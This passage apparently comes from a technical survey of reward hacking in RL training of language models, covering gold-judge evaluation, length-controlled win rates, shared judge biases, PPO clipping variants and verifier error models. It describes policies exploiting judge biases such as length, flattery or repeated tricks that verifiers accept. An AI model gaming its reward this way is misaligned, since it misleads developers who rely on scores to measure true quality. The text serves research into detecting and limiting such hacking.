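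Whether a method looks helpful or harmful can also depend on which quantity is held equal. In the penalty sweep, penalized and unpenalized policies had the same gold reward at equal KL divergence, but the penalized ones had more proxy reward. At equal proxy reward, a penalized policy must therefore be closer to its starting point. Its gold reward would be lower before the peak in gold reward and higher after it, so the same penalty would look harmful early in training and helpful later. A fair comparison shows the whole course of training for several strengths of each method, plotted against more than one of these quantities.

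### Stronger judges as the gold reward

Outside synthetic experiments, researchers often use a stronger language model as the gold judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies to satisfy rubrics for medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they used both GPT-4o-mini and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade the policy's answers to questions from a different benchmark. Claude cost at least 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. In the basic medical run, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%.

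The size of the gap between two judges' scores is weak evidence of reward hacking, because one judge may be more lenient. Yang and colleagues relied instead on how the two sets of scores diverged over time. A judge with a constant bias shifts every score by the same amount, so it can't make rising scores appear to fall. A gold judge whose errors change as the policy changes could, so they also examined which rubric items the training judge wrongly accepted.

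*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) calls comparing mean proxy and gold rewards the standard method, but argues that this misses differences among the highest-scoring responses, which influence training the most. The paper therefore compares the full distributions of the two rewards.

### Win rates and the length of answers

A *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's answer to one from a fixed baseline. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, uses a GPT-4 model as the judge on 805 instructions. This judge prefers long answers, so the plain win rate is a poor way to study policies that learn to write long answers.

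Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how large the effect was. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition. When they asked the same model to be concise, its win rate dropped to 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible it rose to 64.3%. Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta L}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

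Here *θ* is the general quality of the model relative to the baseline, Δ*L* is the difference in length between the two answers, and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference. The last term adjusts for the difficulty of instruction *x*. Setting Δ*L* to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the *length-controlled win rate*, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With this correction, the model's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% when it was told to be brief or detailed. The rank correlation with human votes in Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the increase could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

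The regression can only separate length from quality if each model writes some long and some short answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check this. The estimate may therefore fail for a policy that has learned to make every answer long.

*ODIN* (2024) instead trains many policies with different hyperparameters for each method, plots their win scores against average length, and compares the best score each method achieves at each length. If a method is ahead at every length, longer answers don't explain its lead. This takes many more training runs, but it also shows how much each result depends on tuning.

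Neither approach deals with other biases, such as a preference for flattery or a confident tone. Rafailov and colleagues added a correction for length to the training objective, but their policies still overoptimized.

### Checking against known answers

On mathematics problems with known answers, researchers can train a policy against an LLM judge and measure its accuracy separately, using a program to compare its answers with the answer key. This avoids the biases that a second judge could introduce. Ackermann and colleagues used this method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they trained a small model without regularization, the judge's score rose sharply while accuracy on test questions peaked early, even though the judge's prompt included the correct answer to each problem.

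Lyu and colleagues count hacks directly. Every 10 steps, their policy answers 100 problems twice. They record the share of the 200 responses that use a particular kind of trick and are wrong according to the answer key, even though the judge accepts them. They subtract the share at step 0 so errors the judge was already making before training don't count as hacking.

This is the most direct evidence available, but it covers only tasks with checkable answers. A fall in accuracy alone doesn't establish hacking, because training can also become unstable, or the policy can reach a length limit before it states an answer, as may have happened in Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment. Counting the wrong answers that the judge accepts distinguishes hacking from these failures.

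### The final or the best checkpoint

Comparing final checkpoints includes any decline after a policy's peak, which comparing best checkpoints leaves out. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues tested a method that ignores a random selection of rubric items at each step. For the larger science model, dropping about half the items raised the best gold score from 67.5% to 69.8% and the average over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4%, so most of the benefit came from a smaller decline after the peak.

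They also checked that the method was not just slowing training. The reward on the training tasks was about the same with and without it, but this is weak evidence when both runs are close to the maximum. The timing of the peaks is more convincing, because both runs peaked near step 200 and a method that only slowed training should have delayed the peak.

Comparing final checkpoints instead of best ones can even reverse a ranking. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models of various sizes as judges. They measured quality in Elo points, a scale calculated from wins and losses in pairwise comparisons. With one judge that they had trained for the task, the policy peaked at 803 points but fell to 501 by step 460. With the untrained version of the same judge, the policy peaked lower but scored 542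 at step 460.

Reporting the best checkpoint assumes that a developer would know when to stop training, but the training reward may not show when that is. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that a policy trained with a weak judge did best on an outside medical benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training judge's score was still at or near its highest at the end. Picking the highest of many noisy measurements also slightly exaggerates the result, so Raychev and colleagues averaged the five best checkpoints of each run as well.

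### Judges that share the reward model's biases

All of these measures except the answer key depend on a model with its own biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Suppose training lowers true quality by 0.3 points but teaches the policy a style that the training judge overrates by 1 point. If the evaluating judge overrates the same style by 0.6 points, its score will rise by 0.3 points. This error is largest for the policy that exploits the shared bias most, so the worse of two methods can score higher.

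Reward models and judges often share errors. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that gains on one reward model often failed to appear on another trained on the same data, so a second reward model can catch some hacks. But other hacks received high scores from every model in a group because the models made similar errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between different kinds of judge from different vendors. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overestimate the accuracy of weaker models because they mark wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistakes. The problem may get worse as models improve, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar errors.

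A gold judge can miss flaws in a policy's output. In the story-writing experiments, Raychev and colleagues used a gold judge from the same model family as the policies and the training judges. In one setting, 94% of the best policy's stories began with the same line, and the gold judge still rated them highly. When a different judge compared stories from two sets of policies, it preferred those that the gold judge had ranked higher in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm the ranking.

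A fall in the gold reward is stronger evidence of reward hacking than the lack of a fall is evidence against it, because biases that the gold reward shares with the training reward tend to hide the damage. Using judges from different companies helps with errors specific to one judge, but not if they all grade by the wrong criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, strong judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy to the original model, but strong judges without the rubric preferred the original and rated the trained policy's answers as less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

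## What does clipping do to an update?

Clipping acts on single tokens. Once training has made a token much more or less likely than it was under the old policy, clipping can remove that token from the gradient, so that it stops pushing the policy further in the same direction. Whether it does so depends on the advantage and on the probability ratio

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

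where *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*. The optimizer maximizes the objective that Schulman and colleagues proposed for PPO:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\right]$$

The clip function replaces a ratio below 1 − *ε* with 1 − *ε* and a ratio above 1 + *ε* with 1 + *ε*. A common choice is *ε* = 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. In GRPO, all tokens of a response share the same advantage.

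### Where the gradient vanishes

Take a token that had a probability of 0.5 under the old policy. With *ε* = 0.2, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Advantage | Current probability | Ratio | Objective | Effect on the token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.7 | raises it, back towards 0.5 |
| +1 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 1.1 | raises it |
| +1 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 1.2, constant | none |
| −1 | 0.65 | 1.3 | −1.3 | lowers it, back towards 0.5 |
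| −1 | 0.45 | 0.9 | −0.9 | lowers it |
| −1 | 0.35 | 0.7 | −0.8, constant | none |

Clipping zeroes a token's gradient only when the token has a positive advantage and its probability ratio is already above the upper limit, or when it has a negative advantage and its ratio is already below the lower limit. A token's ratio can also move in the direction opposite to its advantage, because updates for other tokens change the same weights. The gradient then stays active and pushes the ratio back towards 1.

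That pull comes from taking the minimum. With the clip function alone, the gradient would be zero on both sides of the range, and a token whose probability had moved the wrong way would not be pulled back. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried this version in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that it performed extremely badly.

Wherever the gradient is active, its size is proportional to the ratio:

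$$r_t\, A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The update therefore does little to restore the probability of a token that has fallen a long way. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) gives the example of a token with a positive advantage whose probability drops from 0.9 to 0.1, so its weight is only 1/9. A token with a negative advantage that has become ten times as likely has a weight of 10, and PPO sets no upper limit on the weight in this case.

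Clipping stops the objective from raising the token's probability further, but doesn't pull it from 0.65 back to 0.6. A smooth penalty on the ratio would push it down.

### When clipping is active

Every ratio is 1 at the start of a batch, so the first gradient is the same as it would be without clipping. Clipping therefore has no effect in a program that makes only one update per batch, as in the experiment by Moya and colleagues, whatever the value of *ε*. In that case, only the optimizer's settings, such as the learning rate, determine how far the advantages move the policy. Even with several updates per batch, the first can raise a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.7 if the learning rate is high.

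Clipping can take effect from the second update on a batch, whether the program reuses the whole batch or splits it into mini-batches and makes one update on each. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) split 8,192 responses into 16 mini-batches, the same numbers as in the DeepSeek-R1 run. The program used each response only once, but some tokens in the last mini-batch may have left the clipping range before the program reached them. Clipping can then remove them from the update before the policy has learned anything from their responses.

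Schulman and colleagues compared training with and without clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Without clipping or a penalty, the average score was −0.39, because on one task training made the policy much worse than a random one. With clipping, the average was 0.76 for *ε* = 0.1, 0.82 for 0.2 and 0.70 for 0.3. The scores measured the reward the policy was learning to maximize, so these results concern stability, not reward hacking.

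When training language models, the ratio may not start at exactly 1, because many systems generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another, and small numerical differences give the same model slightly different token probabilities in each. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers typically recompute the old probabilities with the training program, which makes the ratio start at exactly 1. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) advises against this. In its experiments, training collapsed when the limits were measured from recomputed probabilities, and a method that had been stable with the original probabilities became unstable with recomputed ones. Without recomputation, clipping can affect even the first update, mostly for rare tokens, whose ratios are the most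 sensitive to numerical error.

### What clipping leaves unbounded

Clipping removes a token from the gradient once its ratio passes the limit in the direction its advantage favors, but the ratio can still go well beyond that limit. With *ε* = 0.2, Wang and colleagues measured ratios above 4 on almost all of their control tasks. The main cause is that all samples share the same model weights, so an update from one sample can change the ratios of others. Suppose "Certainly" has a positive advantage for two prompts. It has become 1.3 times as likely for the first, so clipping removes it from the gradient there, but its ratio for the second is still within the limits. An update that makes it more likely for the second prompt will probably also make it more likely for the first.

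Wang and colleagues proved that a small step pushes a clipped ratio further out whenever the gradient of the whole batch points partly in the same direction as that sample's gradient. Across more than a million samples, this condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. Momentum adds to the effect because it carries over part of earlier gradients. Wang and colleagues reversed the slope of the objective outside the clipping range, so that a sample's gradient would push its ratio back if it had gone too far.

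*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) reports similar behaviour with a tighter clipping range. With *ε* = 0.1 and a learning rate that fell steadily to zero, ratios on a simulated walking task still reached about 4.5 at the top and 0.007 at the bottom, and grew further with more passes over each batch. The researchers got better results by dropping clipping and moving on to a new batch once the ratios' average distance from 1 passed a threshold. Both studies used small networks that control simulated robots, so the numbers may not carry over to language models, although those also share weights between samples.

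The ratio also measures only the change in the sampled token's probability. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the policy sampled the first. If an update leaves the first at 0.5, cuts the second to 0.0001 and raises the third to 0.4999, the ratio is still 1, but the KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is about 2.2 nats. Wang and colleagues proved more generally that keeping the sampled ratio within its range does not bound the KL divergence.

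Even if every ratio stayed within its range, small moves could still add up over many batches, because the ratio starts again from 1 each time. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.01 and rises by the nominal maximum of 1.2 in every batch:

| Batches | Probability | Multiple of the starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 6.2 |
| 15 | 0.154 | 15.4 |
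| 20 | 0.383 | 38.3 |

If the other tokens keep their relative proportions, each of the twenty moves has a KL divergence of at most 0.01 nats from the new distribution to the old one, but the KL divergence from the final distribution to the original is about 1.1 nats. Clipping therefore only loosely limits the speed of training, and it doesn't limit how far the policy ends up from the reference model.

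Tightening the range slows this growth but doesn't prevent it. With *ε* = 0.1, the same token would need 39 batches instead of 20 to pass 0.38. With *ε* = 0.2, a token that starts at one in a million could reach a probability of one half in 72 batches, and the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run had 650. A hack that depends on a single token could come to dominate a policy's outputs without exceeding the nominal limit, provided it appeared in enough samples to be reinforced in each batch.

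The limit is looser still for longer passages, because the ratios of their tokens multiply. If each token of a ten-token phrase becomes 1.2 times as likely within one batch, the whole phrase becomes about 6.2 times as likely.

### Why rare tokens have less room to move

A fixed range for the ratio allows different absolute changes depending on a token's starting probability. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token at probability 0.01 can rise to 0.012, while a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, a change fifty times as large. For a token at 0.9, the upper limit has no effect because it would be 1.08, and a probability can't exceed 1.

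*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.08, which can rise by only 0.016 before its gradient vanishes. Allowing it to rise by 0.4 would require an *ε* of 5, which would remove any upper limit for common tokens. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, far outside the clipping range, though it gains less than 0.01 of the total probability. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 is a much larger change, 0.19 of the total, but its ratio of 0.81 is just inside the range.

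In training runs, clipping mostly removes rare tokens. Yu and colleagues found that tokens that reached the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. Qi and colleagues listed the tokens that clipping removed most often while a model trained on mathematics. Many were numbers and symbols, and others were words that organize an argument, such as "Wait", "Next", "Thus" and "Since". They regard this as a flaw because these tokens help a model reason. The effect on reward hacking could be good or bad, because the limit slows the growth of any unusual behaviour that depends on rare tokens, whether that behaviour is a better method or a hack.

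### A wider upper limit and a limit on whole responses

*DAPO*, from ByteDance and several universities, raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and keeps the lower limit at 0.8. In ordinary GRPO training, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell quickly until the responses to some prompts were nearly identical. *DAPO* suggests that the upper limit may have been holding back rare tokens. It keeps the lower limit unchanged because a looser one would let training push tokens down to a probability of zero. Entropy stayed higher with the new upper limit. When the paper's techniques were added one at a time, this one raised accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 36% to 38%, and all of them together raised it from 30% to 50%.

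In a single batch, the change is modest for a rare token, whose probability can now rise from 0.01 to 0.0128 instead of 0.012. The difference compounds over many batches, so the token in the earlier example would pass 0.38 after 15 batches instead of 20.

Zheng and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, proposed group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which applies a single limit to the whole response. They argue that if the reward belongs to the response, the ratio should too. GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios:

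$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens. Averaging makes *s* much steadier than the individual ratios, so the clipping range has to be much narrower. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9997 to 1.0004, compared with 0.8 to 1.27 for GRPO.

GSPO's limits are looser than they look because they apply to the average change per token. For a response of 1,000 tokens, an *s* of 1.0004 means the whole response has become 1.49 times as likely. For 10,000 tokens the factor is about 55, and a single token could account for all of that increase if the others kept their probabilities.

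GSPO removed about a hundred times as many tokens from the gradient as GRPO did, but learned faster for the same amount of computation. It also stabilized *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parts for each token. In one such model with 48 layers, a single update changed about 10% of the parts used for the same response, which made token ratios fluctuate. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) suggests that the benefit comes from the clipping itself. In its experiments, a version that kept GSPO's clipping but didn't weight the gradient by the ratio had learning curves that mostly overlapped with those of the full method.

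### Capped weights

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a similar problem with rare tokens. After the first update on a batch, clipping removed them from all later ones. The report therefore introduced clipped importance sampling policy optimization (CISPO), which caps each token's weight and keeps its gradient:

$$\min(r_t,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

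The optimizer treats the capped weight as a constant. In the earlier example, the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen from 0.5 to 0.65. PPO's gradient for that token is zero, but CISPO with a cap of 1.2 still pushes its probability up with a weight of 1.2. Lambert explains that every token keeps a gradient proportional to its advantage, and the cap only limits how much the ratio can amplify it. Despite its name, CISPO keeps the incentive to move outside the range, which PPO's clipping removes.

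Qi and colleagues argue that this amounts to having no trust region. They trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should have approached 100% accuracy. Instead, both CISPO and the same method without a cap collapsed, and CISPO collapsed sooner. They set the cap at 3 in this test and at 5 in larger runs, where CISPO was unstable in only some settings. MiniMax has kept the method for newer models, so the instability isn't inevitable.

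### Limits based on divergence

Divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), proposed by Qi and colleagues, keeps PPO's rule about direction but replaces the ratio limit. It removes a token from the gradient only if the advantage is pushing its ratio further from 1 and the distribution at that position has already moved too far. Measuring the exact distance over the whole vocabulary would take too much memory, so the simplest version groups together all tokens except the sampled one. The total variation is then the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. With a threshold of 0.15, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.16 before its gradient vanishes. If the probability of a token with a negative advantage has fallen from 0.99 to 0.80, DPPO stops pushing it down, whereas PPO would continue.

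DPPO reached nearly perfect accuracy in the test where CISPO collapsed. Qi and colleagues traced most of the instability to at most 0.5% of the updates, those on tokens in poorly scored responses whose probability had already fallen by more than 0.5. Blocking only these updates stabilized training. In another experiment, they lifted ordinary clipping only for tokens with an old probability below 0.1, which made learning faster. Lifting only the upper limit for these tokens kept entropy high but barely sped up learning. Lifting only the lower limit sped up learning at first, but entropy then collapsed and performance fell.

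BandPO (band-constrained policy optimization) starts from a limit on divergence as well, but converts it into a range for the ratio. Li and colleagues prove that the most extreme ratio allowed by such a limit occurs when all the other tokens keep their relative proportions. The calculation then involves only the token's old probability *p* and the size of the limit *δ*. For total variation, the range is

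$$1 - \frac{\delta}{p} \;\le\; r_t \;\le\; 1 + \frac{\delta}{p}$$

so every token can gain or lose the same amount of probability, as long as it stays between 0 and 1. For KL divergence there is no such formula, and the program has to find the limits numerically. Li and colleagues used KL divergence in their experiments, mostly with a limit of 0.05 nats. Averaged over three sets of competition problems, BandPO's accuracy was 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points higher than that of ordinary GRPO and 0.8 to 3.1 points higher than with *DAPO*'s upper limit. Loosening the range for common tokens made the results worse.

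Returning to the token at 0.01 shows how much faster these rules let rare behaviour spread, if training pushes the token to the nominal limit in every batch:

| Rule | Maximum from 0.01 | Maximum from 0.5 | Batches to pass 0.38 from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, *ε* = 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.60 | 20 |
| DAPO, upper limit 1.28 | 0.0128 | 0.64 | 15 |
| BandPO, total variation 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 4 |
| DPPO, total variation 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 3 |

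A rare hack could therefore spread much faster under BandPO or DPPO than under PPO. Low learning rates may keep most tokens well short of these limits, so the difference could be smaller in practice.

### Which variants developers use, and what their papers measured

Published accounts from 2026 show both GSPO and CISPO in use. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a May model report, describes training with an adapted CISPO that keeps the weight between zero and an upper cap. Alibaba used GSPO for its Qwen3 models in 2025, and *ACLArena* (2026), a September paper on training agents in several stages, uses it throughout. These are only a few published examples, and developers who don't disclose their methods may use other ones.

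The case for these variants is based almost entirely on stability and accuracy. Yu and colleagues measured accuracy and entropy on mathematics, and they chose a rule-based reward to avoid the hacking they associated with reward models. Zheng and colleagues reported training reward and results on mathematics and programming. Li and colleagues also measured accuracy and entropy on mathematics. None of the three tested whether their method made a policy more or less likely to exploit a faulty reward.

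In addition to their mathematics experiments, Qi and colleagues used DPPO and GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model against a learned reward model. After 150 steps, the reward was 51.3 with DPPO and 36.7 with GRPO. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 80.9% with DPPO, 77.1% with GRPO and 59.4% for the initial model. The researchers chose the checkpoint at step 150 because later ones had higher rewards but lower AlpacaEval scores, which they took as a sign of reward hacking.

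The paper does not report those later win rates, so the experiment doesn't show whether DPPO hacks more or less than GRPO. Even with them, it would be difficult to compare the two methods at equal proxy reward, because GRPO's reward at step 450 was 45.2, still below DPPO's reward at step 150.

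## Why are limits on each update expected to reduce hacking, and does the reasoning hold?

Clipping was introduced in PPO to keep training stable. The case that it also reduces reward hacking rests on other arguments: that a reward model is most accurate near its training data, that slower change leaves time to stop training, that clipping prevents overconfidence, and that trust-region theory guarantees improvement. The argument about slower change is the soundest, but it implies only that clipping delays hacking.

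### Staying where the reward model is accurate

Reward models make more errors on responses unlike their training data, and *ODIN* attributes reward hacking to this weakness. A policy whose responses stay close to that data should therefore run into fewer of these errors.

This is a good argument for staying close to the reference model, if the reward model's training data came from a similar model. But clipping acts on the distance from the old policy, and the old policy changes with every batch. Suppose the reward model is reliable within 10 nats of the reference model, and each batch moves the policy by 0.01 nats per response. If successive moves point in unrelated directions, their KL divergences roughly add up, and the policy needs about 1,000 batches to leave the reliable region. If they all point the same way, the square roots of the KL divergences add up, and it needs only about 32.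 Training against a fixed reward model tends to keep moving the policy in the same direction, which fits the roughly quadratic growth in KL divergence that Gao and colleagues measured.

The argument would apply better to clipping if developers regularly retrained the reward model on recent responses, because the reliable region would then move with the policy. Ackermann and colleagues also assume that a reward model is more accurate in some regions than in others, but they propose steering the policy towards the accurate regions instead of limiting how far it moves.

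### Slowing the drift

Smaller updates slow the policy's drift from the reference model, as Gao and colleagues noted about PPO, and this gives a developer more chances to stop at a good point. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, the gold reward in their formula peaks at 1.36. If the developer measures true quality only every 50 steps and the distance *d* grows by 1 every 10 steps, the first check comes at *d* = 5, where the gold reward has already fallen to 0.98, and the second comes at *d* = 10, where it is −1.51. If *d* grows by 1 every 100 steps, one of the checks comes at *d* = 2.5, where the gold reward is within 0.01 of its peak.

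Slower training does not by itself raise the peak in true quality or prevent the fall after it, so checking the fast run every 5 steps would work just as well if the developer has the resources to do so. Slower training also does not help a developer who has no measure of true quality and trains until the proxy reward stops rising.

### Preventing overconfidence

*ODIN* also argues that clipping in particular keeps the policy from becoming overconfident about a highly scored sample, because the sample stops contributing to the update once its ratio passes 1 + *ε*. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) makes a similar argument for diffusion and flow-matching models, which typically generate images. It adds that the ratios in flow-matching models are biased, so clipping fails to stop overconfident updates there.

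How much a limit on each update helps depends on whether the scoring error repeats. Suppose a judge accepts a bad response by chance, and the response contains a token with a probability of 0.01. With *ε* = 0.2, clipping might keep that probability near 0.012 when it would otherwise have reached 0.05. But if the judge accepts the same trick every time, each new batch reinforces it, and clipping only slows the increase. Clipping therefore protects best against random errors, which are less dangerous than repeated ones.

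Clipping can make a policy's responses more predictable. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied training in which a coin flip decides each reward, so the rewards carry no information. They showed, in theory and in experiments, that clipping then lowers the policy's entropy. A plausible reason is that the upper limit stops chance increases in probability sooner for rare tokens than for common ones. The result may differ with a real reward model, since *ODIN* reports a modest benefit from a tighter clipping range.

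### What trust-region theory guarantees

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, came with a proof of steady improvement. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, considered an agent that passes through a series of states and chooses an action in each. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. They proved that

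$$V(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, D_{\max}^2$$

where

$$L(\pi_{\text{new}}) = V(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \sum_s \rho_{\text{old}}(s) \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)\, A_{\text{old}}(s,a)$$

*V* is the expected total reward. The discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *L* estimates the new policy's total reward from *ρ*, the discounted frequency with which the old policy visits each state. It accounts for the new policy's choices but not for how those choices change which states are visited. *A*_max is the largest absolute advantage of any action, and *D*_max is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state.

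The last term of the bound covers the error in *L*. If the policy doesn't change, this term is zero and the right-hand side equals *V* for the old policy. An update that raises the right-hand side above that value therefore also raises *V*, and if every update maximizes the right-hand side, *V* never falls.

But *V* measures whatever reward the training program uses. With a faulty proxy, the theorem guarantees only that the proxy reward won't fall, and true quality still can. In the earlier example, three responses have true values of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy scores of 0, 2 and 3. A policy that picks the worst and best responses equally often averages 1.5 on both measures. Suppose an update moves 0.05 of the probability from each of these to the middle response, a total variation of only 0.1. *L* has no error here because a single choice leads to no further states, so the improvement in proxy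 reward is certain. The average proxy score rises to 1.55, while the average true value falls to 1.45. A smaller step in the same direction would make both changes smaller, but the proxy score would still rise and the true value would still fall.

Even for the proxy reward, the guarantee is weak. With *γ* = 0.99 and *A*_max = 1, the factor in front of *D*²_max is 39,600, and Schulman and colleagues noted that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm instead sets a fixed limit on the average KL divergence, which the proof doesn't cover. Developers usually train language models without discounting, so *γ* = 1 and the factor is infinite. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the theoretical trust region then contains only the old policy, so no update is allowed.

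Qi and colleagues derived a bound for training without discounting. For responses of up to *T* tokens and a largest absolute reward of *R*_max, its error term is 2*R*_max*T*(*T* − 1)*D*²_max. This grows with the square of the length, so the bound is of little use for long responses. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider a 4,096-token response with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at each token. A bound of the same form allows an error of up to 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1. Bringing the error below 1 would require a divergence under 0.00000006 nats at every token. Their tightest new bound still allows an error of 4.1 in a similar example.

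Clipping doesn't enforce such a limit anyway, because it depends only on the tokens that the old policy sampled. Li and colleagues add that removing a token from the gradient leaves the two policies as far apart as before, so they propose discarding a whole response if any position exceeds the limit. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that the clipped objective has guarantees of improvement under another theory, mirror learning. Those guarantees too concern the reward being maximized.

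### When do bad responses win?

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of training with an unreliable verifier. In this model, the responses to a prompt fall into a few types, such as different approaches to a problem, and each type is either good or bad. The verifier accepts good responses with probability TPR (the true positive rate) and bad ones with probability FPR (the false positive rate). The model tracks *p*, the probability that the policy writes a bad response.

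Everything turns on the difference between the two acceptance rates, *J* = TPR − FPR, known as Youden's index. The verifier accepts a share *q* = TPR − *Jp* of all responses, so the standard deviation of the reward is *σ* = √(*q*(1 − *q*)). After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by *σ*, the average advantages are

$$A_{\text{good}} = \frac{Jp}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{bad}} = -\frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma}$$

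If the policy is a softmax choice among the types, *p* changes with each update at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\, C\, \frac{J}{\sigma}\, \big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

Here *η* is the learning rate. *C* is positive, at most 2, and largest when one type dominates the good responses and another dominates the bad ones. The squared term makes change slow when nearly all responses are good or nearly all are bad. Since every factor except *J* is positive, the sign of *J* alone determines whether the share of bad responses shrinks toward zero or grows toward one.

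For example, take two verifiers and a policy that starts with 50% bad responses, and let *ηC* be 0.01:

| | Informative verifier | Misleading verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Good responses accepted | 90% | 60% |
| Bad responses accepted | 40% | 80% |
| *J* | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Initial advantage of good responses | +0.52 | −0.22 |
| Initial advantage of bad responses | −0.52 | +0.22 |
| Bad responses after 1,000 updates | 11% | 74% |
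| Bad responses in the long run | 0% | 100% |

The informative verifier accepts 40% of bad responses, yet the policy eventually stops producing them. In this model, the verifier's errors slow learning but don't change its outcome, as long as *J* stays positive.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, without a reference penalty, while randomly flipping unit-test results. The original model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. After 1,410 updates, it solved 20.8% with accurate tests, 18.6% with *J* = 0.7, 13.4% with *J* = 0 and 0.16% with *J* = −0.1. Part of that last drop may have come from responses that hit the length limit and scored zero. The runs were too short to show whether training with noisy tests would eventually match training with accurate ones.

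With *J* = 0.3, the model solved 16.0% of problems when the verifier's only errors were rejecting good programs, and 14.6% when its only errors were accepting bad ones. The equation can account for this difference. On a prompt where 87% of responses are bad, *σ* is about 0.19 with wrong rejections and 0.44 with wrong acceptances, so *p* initially falls more than twice as fast with wrong rejections.

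Random flips are not hacks, because they don't favour any particular kind of bad program. The model also assumes that all bad responses are equally likely to be accepted. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts 90% of good responses, 10% of ordinary bad ones and every response that uses a certain trick. If the policy starts with 50% good responses, 49% ordinary bad ones and 1% that use the trick, *J* is 0.78. Training mostly removes the ordinary bad responses, so the trick makes up a growing share of the bad responses that remain. *J* then falls towards 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and eventually most responses use the trick. Rad and colleagues recommend estimating *J* early, but a positive value at the start doesn't rule out hacking later. Their equations allow the verifier's error rates to change during training, but their experiments kept them fixed.

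### Clipping drops out, but the reference penalty doesn't

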